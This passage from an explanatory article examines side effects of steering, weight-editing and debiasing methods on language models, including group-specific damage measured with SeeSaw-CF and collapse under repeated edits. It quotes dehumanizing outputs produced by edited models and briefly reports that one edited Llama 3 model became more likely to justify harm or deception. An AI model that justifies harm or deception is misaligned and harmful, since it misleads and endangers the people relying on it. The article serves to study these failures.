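It's unclear how much of that improvement comes from the demographic directions. The method also translates each prompt into a randomly chosen language and adds a direction for that language, which could increase variety without any information about the group. The noise is random, so it can't reproduce which subjects a group's members disagree on.

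### Whose picture of the group a direction encodes

These demographic directions come from the model's own responses when it is told to play, for example, a married person. If the model learned about a group mostly from outsiders, the direction will probably encode how outsiders see the group, and a larger α will exaggerate that view.

Robbani found that steering through a seemingly faithful location can backfire. For groups defined by race and religion, patching head 16 alone moved predictions away from the target group's real answers. In all 12 pairs, it did worse than patching a random head. General disruption doesn't explain this, because scrambling the patched numbers disturbed the output twice as much but pushed it in no consistent direction.

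Even an accurate direction must be added at the right strength, α. If the model doesn't rescale its activations afterward, adding the direction at the last layer multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(αs), where s measures how strongly the direction favors the first answer. When s is 1, a model that starts at 50/50 moves to 73/27 if α is 1, and to more than 99 percent for the first answer if α is 5. Strong steering can therefore erase disagreement within a group, much as RLHF with a weak KL penalty does. Because s differs between questions, no single α will suit them all.

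## What edits change beyond their target

A developer who edits a model's weights usually wants to change one fact or stereotype and leave everything else the same. But the edit also affects words whose keys resemble the targeted key. The usual tests of editing average these side effects across all groups, which hides whether some groups are affected more than others.

### Effects on other people

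*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) introduces SeeSaw-CF, a dataset for separating the side effects of edits by group. It contains 3,516 edits to facts about real people, each changing one of five properties: field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language. It also includes about 735,000 fill-in prompts and 27,000 prompts for longer text to test what else changes after an edit.

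One edit makes the model give English instead of Dutch as the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The test measures how this edit changes the model's confidence about other people who already have the new value, such as Barack Obama. Before and after the edit, the researchers give the model the prompt "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is" and subtract the probability of "Dutch" from the probability of "English". If this difference fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the change in confidence would be −0.1. For each edit, they search Wikidata, a public database, for up to 100 men and 100 women with the new value, and label them by race, geographic origin and gender.

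The study tested fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT on GPT-J. The table shows how much GPT-J's confidence about people's citizenship changed, on average, after an edit to another person's citizenship. Asterisks mark statistically significant falls.

| Group | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.02 | −0.10* | 0.07 |
| East Asian | −0.03* | −0.22* | 0.07 |
| Jewish | −0.01* | 0.03 | 0.01 |
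| South Asian | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Latino | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| White | −0.02* | −0.03* | −0.01* |

MEND did the most damage, and it affected some groups more than others. Confidence dropped by 0.28 for people from East Asia and 0.20 for people from Africa, but only 0.02 for people from North America. The drop was not always largest for minorities, though. After MEND edits to place of birth, confidence fell by 0.15 for white people and 0.13 for Black people. Differences between men and women were small for all three methods.

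Halevy and colleagues treat any change in confidence of zero or more as ideal, but a large rise can also be a side effect. The people in the test already have the value that the edit introduces, so if a model started calling everyone female, it would do very well on women. Something like this may have happened with MEND, because its gender edits raised confidence by at least 0.89 in every racial group with data. Testing people who have the old value would show whether it did.

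The researchers also applied MEMIT to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the chat or instruction-trained version of each. Mistral-instruct had the most losses, counted by combinations of a group and a property, such as Black people's native languages. MEMIT lowered the model's confidence in 9 of 35 combinations for geographic origin (25.7 percent), 10 of 30 for race (33 percent) and 3 of 8 for gender (37.5 percent). All three gender losses concern men.

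The losses in Mistral-instruct were also tiny, and no significant one exceeded 0.014. GPT-J had fewer losses under MEMIT, but some were much larger, including a 0.08 fall in confidence about Western Europeans' native languages. The number of losses therefore exaggerates how badly Mistral-instruct did.

### Why an average hides this

The standard measure of side effects is specificity, a model's average accuracy on facts that an edit should not change. MEMIT did well on this measure in its developers' test of 10,000 edits.

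A test's average mostly reflects its majority group. Suppose 90 percent of the people in a test are white and 10 percent are East Asian. If confidence falls by 0.03 for white people and 0.22 for East Asian people, as it did with MEND, the average fall is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.049, which looks minor. Such an imbalance is realistic, since the dataset Halevy and colleagues started from consists mostly of white men. Gains for one group can also cancel out losses for another in the average.

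Accuracy misses even more, because it changes only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. If the lead for "English" shrank from 0.8 to 0.1, accuracy would stay the same. Specificity also weights every error equally, whether the model names the wrong city or describes a person as an animal.

### Effects on the edited person

Edits to one property of a person also made the models less accurate about that person's other properties, especially field of work. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a MEMIT edit changed how often each model ranked the person's real field first.

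| Property edited | GPT-J | Llama 2 | Llama 2-chat | Mistral | Mistral-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | −10 | −38 | −2 | −29 | −29 |
| Gender | −17 | −32 | −6 | −31 | −33 |
| Citizenship | −5 | −31 | +4 | −34 | −22 |

These losses are far larger than the changes in confidence about other people. GPT-J had low accuracy even before the gender edits, ranking the right field first for 24 percent of people. That share fell to 7 percent when the edits were made with MEMIT and to 2 percent with MEND.

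Halevy and colleagues interpret this as evidence of strong gender and nationality biases, but the way MEMIT works suggests a simpler explanation. MEMIT changes the value that the model retrieves for a person's name. That value probably carries much of the model's information about the person, so editing one fact might damage others. Editing someone's field of work also lowered accuracy on their citizenship by 2 to 21 points. A comparison with edits unrelated to demographics, such as the instrument a person plays, would help separate the two explanations. The test also records only whether the right field came first, so it can't show whether the model replaced "physics" with a stereotypically female field or with chemistry.

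The longer texts give more direct evidence of bias. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after a MEMIT edit. They scored each of seven flaws 1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference. Sexism averaged 0.51 after gender edits, and xenophobia averaged 0.17 after citizenship edits. Citizenship edits also produced smaller but significant increases in racism, classism and unprompted mentions of religion. Edits to field of work produced no significant change.

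Some edits led the model to produce dehumanizing descriptions. After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender to female, the model's description began "Arthur Leonard Schawlow is a female cat". After another edit changed the mathematician Michel Chasles's citizenship from French to stateless, the model described him as "a legal concept that emerged in the wake of the Holocaust".

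Part of the increase in sexism may come from bias the model already had when describing women. Most gender edits turned men into women, and the annotators' definition of sexism covered negative statements about women and too much attention to their family lives. A description of a man is unlikely to meet that definition. Comparing the edited texts with the unedited model's descriptions of real women would show how much sexism the edit added. Existing bias would not explain the cat, which looks like damage from the edit itself.

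Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women are among the people most likely to need such a correction, and that editing could produce dehumanizing text about them. But SeeSaw-CF has only two values for gender, and the analysis leaves out non-binary people.

### Evidence from a newer model

No one appears to have published a replication of these results by demographic group, and the models involved date from 2021 to 2023. The closest newer evidence comes from Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, then had a language model compare free-form answers from the edited and unedited versions and propose descriptions of the differences. Another language model then tried to use each description to tell apart new answers from the two versions.

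About 37 of 50 descriptions passed this test on prompts from a collection designed to elicit stereotypes. According to one, the edited model turned entertainers into political figures, often connected with the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change.

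The descriptions that passed separated the two versions only moderately well. Given one answer from each version, the second language model would rank them correctly about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Pope and colleagues did not compare groups, so their study supports the finding that a few edits can distort unrelated biographies, but not the finding that the distortion is worse for some groups.

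### Debiasing edits that overshoot

An edit meant to weaken a stereotype can replace it with the opposite assumption. In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) used four fact-editing methods, including ROME, MEND and MEMIT, to weaken the links between professions and gender in Llama 3.2 3B. Before editing, the model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53 percent of the time and "he" 2 percent. After editing, it continued with "she" 0 percent of the time and "he" 100 percent. Across many professions, the average gap between the two pronouns' probabilities grew from 0.26 to between 0.90 and 0.98.

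The edited models also stopped responding to gender cues in the prompt. In a second test, each prompt included a cue such as "his" or "her", and the score was the probability of the matching pronoun minus that of the other one. The score fell from 0.50 to zero with all four methods. A model unaffected by the cues would score zero if half of the cues were male and half female. An edited model could use "he" for a nurse the user had just called "her".

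### Whether reducing one bias worsens others

BiasEdit avoids this problem by aiming for equal probabilities, but it can still affect biases it doesn't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (first released in November 2025) tested BiasEdit alongside three methods that leave the weights unchanged, using ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One method adds an instruction to avoid bias to the prompt. The other two remove a bias direction from the activations, either at the second-to-last layer ("logit steering") or at each of the last five layers ("activation patching"). This activation patching is different from the patching used to locate facts.

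The researchers applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion and profession bias one at a time, for a total of 160 runs. They measured all four biases after each run, which gave 640 results. The test used StereoSet items whose options are whole sentences. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the stereotyped option is "He doesn't speak English" and the irrelevant one is "Dogs have funny tails".

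They combined bias and language ability in a single number, the ICAT score:

ICAT = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50.

Here s is the stereotype score, the percentage of choices that are stereotyped. The language score is the percentage of items where the model prefers the stereotyped or anti-stereotyped option to the irrelevant one. A model with a language score of 90 and an s of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72. A perfect model gets 100, and one that guesses gets 50.

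Targeting race lowered the average ICAT score by 1.70 on race and by 3.20 on profession. Targeting profession lowered the score on profession by 3.16. The researchers report both falls on profession as significant, with p-values of about 0.03, but the full grid has 16 combinations of targeted and measured bias, so chance could plausibly produce one or two results this strong. The 40 runs behind each average also reuse the same ten models.

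Overall, the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6 percent of runs, while scores for untargeted biases worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of measurements. These figures don't show that harm is more common than benefit, because one covers targeted biases and the other covers untargeted ones. A comparison of how often untargeted scores worsened and how often they improved would show this, but it is missing.

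The paper ranks the methods by how often they reduced the targeted stereotype, regardless of any harm they did elsewhere. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5 percent of runs, the prompt in 45 percent, activation patching in 42.5 percent and logit steering in 35 percent. BiasEdit's results also varied the most. It produced the three largest improvements in untargeted biases, but in one of those the language score fell by more than 20 percent. The researchers edited the second-to-last layer of every model for consistency, so BiasEdit might do better with a layer chosen for each model.

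The best and worst side effects both involved religion. The researchers suggest that models store religion in a way that is closely linked to race and gender. The results could also be due to chance, because the test has only 78 items on religion. The January 2026 journal version of *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* warns that the small number of items makes the religion scores less stable.

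Other studies have found that reducing one bias can reduce others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that targeting gender and race bias in three small models of an older type also improved scores for religion, nationality and physical appearance. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Their methods, which include training and having the model revise its own answers, cut bias on untargeted traits by up to 14.8 percent. Getting a model to check for stereotypes in general may carry over to new groups better than changing one association.

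Earlier evidence of beneficial side effects is weaker. When Yan and colleagues edited one kind of bias in Llama 2 and tested the others, the model's preference reversed in about 30 percent of the untargeted pairs, which they took as a sign that the method had potential. But MEMIT edits aimed at race reversed 35 percent of the race pairs and 30 percent of the gender pairs, so the target made little difference. The unedited model had preferred the stereotype in every pair they tested, so any disturbance could reverse some pairs, and the test could not count any as getting worse.

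### Harm to people or shifts in probability

An ICAT score can fall for reasons that have little to do with bias. If the model that scores 72 loses 1.70 points, stereotyped choices could have risen from 60 to 60.9 percent, or bias could have stayed the same while the language score fell from 90 to 87.9, which would affect everyone who uses the model. The score can also hide large changes. A model with a language score of 75 and an s of 52 also gets 72, though it picks an irrelevant sentence, such as the remark about dogs' tails, a quarter of the time.

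Like the earlier bias tests, ICAT is also limited by its use of prepared sentences instead of the model's own writing. A model may rank "He doesn't speak English" above the alternative and still never write it. The researchers also cite critics of StereoSet who doubt that all of its "stereotypes" are harmful or even make sense. ICAT is therefore a reasonable warning that an edit has disturbed a model, but it does not measure harm to people. The annotators' review of GPT-J's descriptions comes closer to measuring harm, though it covers only 252 pairs.

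Tests of a model's answers can show side effects that matter more directly to users. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them with multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In half of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, if the text mentions a male and a female teacher and the question is which one is bad, the right response may be that no one can tell.

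Overall accuracy improved for every trait in all three models, but on the questions without an answer, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three. Llama 3.1 8B also did worse on these questions for disability and sexual orientation. Many of the training examples rewarded naming a specific person, which may have made the models more likely to do so without evidence. Some of Mistral's overall gain came from following the answer format more often. The researchers scored only whether an answer was right, so the results don't show whether the new errors followed stereotypes.

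### Damage from repeated edits

Correcting what a model knows about a group could take thousands of edits, made over time as errors are found. Older editing methods break down under this many successive edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that Llama models produced strings of random punctuation after a series of medical edits with MEMIT. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to repeated edits gradually disrupting a few dominant directions in the weights that the model's general abilities depend on.

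Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why some methods withstand more edits than others. MEMIT, used one edit at a time, protects what the model learned in pretraining but not the earlier edits. AlphaEdit, a newer method, protects the earlier edits too. Both methods still failed within about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, while making all 10,000 edits at once left the model working.

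Their own method makes edits one at a time but arrives at the weights that a single batch would have produced. It keeps a running summary of all earlier keys, and it calculates each edit's target from the original model, so earlier edits don't distort later ones. They prove limits on how large the edited weights can become after t edits:

- with no protection for earlier edits, original size + a × t
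- with protection for earlier edits, original size + c × (1 + ln t)
- with the batch-equivalent method, original size + c

Here a and c are constants. After 10,000 edits, 1 + ln t is about 10, so the second limit allows roughly ten times as much growth as the third. These limits describe worst cases, but the measured weight growth followed the same ranking.

The table shows results for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, in percentages.

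| Edits | Gives the new answer | Gives it when rephrased | Unrelated answers preserved | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

Scores on general knowledge tests hardly declined, but the score for unrelated answers was very low from the start. That score fell only slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, so it may partly reflect a strict scoring rule. On a second set of facts, the score for unrelated answers stayed between 37 and 38 percent. Whether or not the scoring rule contributed, a good score on general knowledge tests doesn't show that edits leave unrelated facts unchanged.

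Other recent methods also preserve a model's general abilities through many more edits than MEMIT does. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that with three of them, Llama 3 8B largely kept its scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits. In *HiEdit* (2026), the edited model performed close to the unedited one on most tasks after 10,000 edits, while most competing methods led to sharp declines after 5,000.

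Results conflict for methods that take the change another editor has calculated and limit its size or direction. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports that generated text was still good after 15,000 edits with SPHERE, one such method. Liu and colleagues found that SPHERE and three similar methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. But they had added these methods to a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't protect earlier edits. This may explain the difference, since their theory implies that such methods are only as stable as the editor they're added to.

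These newer methods make large numbers of factual corrections much more practical. But the tests of general ability cover skills such as judging sentiment, grammar and logical inference. A model could keep those skills and still become less accurate about East Asian people's citizenship or describe a woman as a cat. A developer who edits facts about a group's members would still need to run checks like those in SeeSaw-CF, include non-binary people and break down the results by group.
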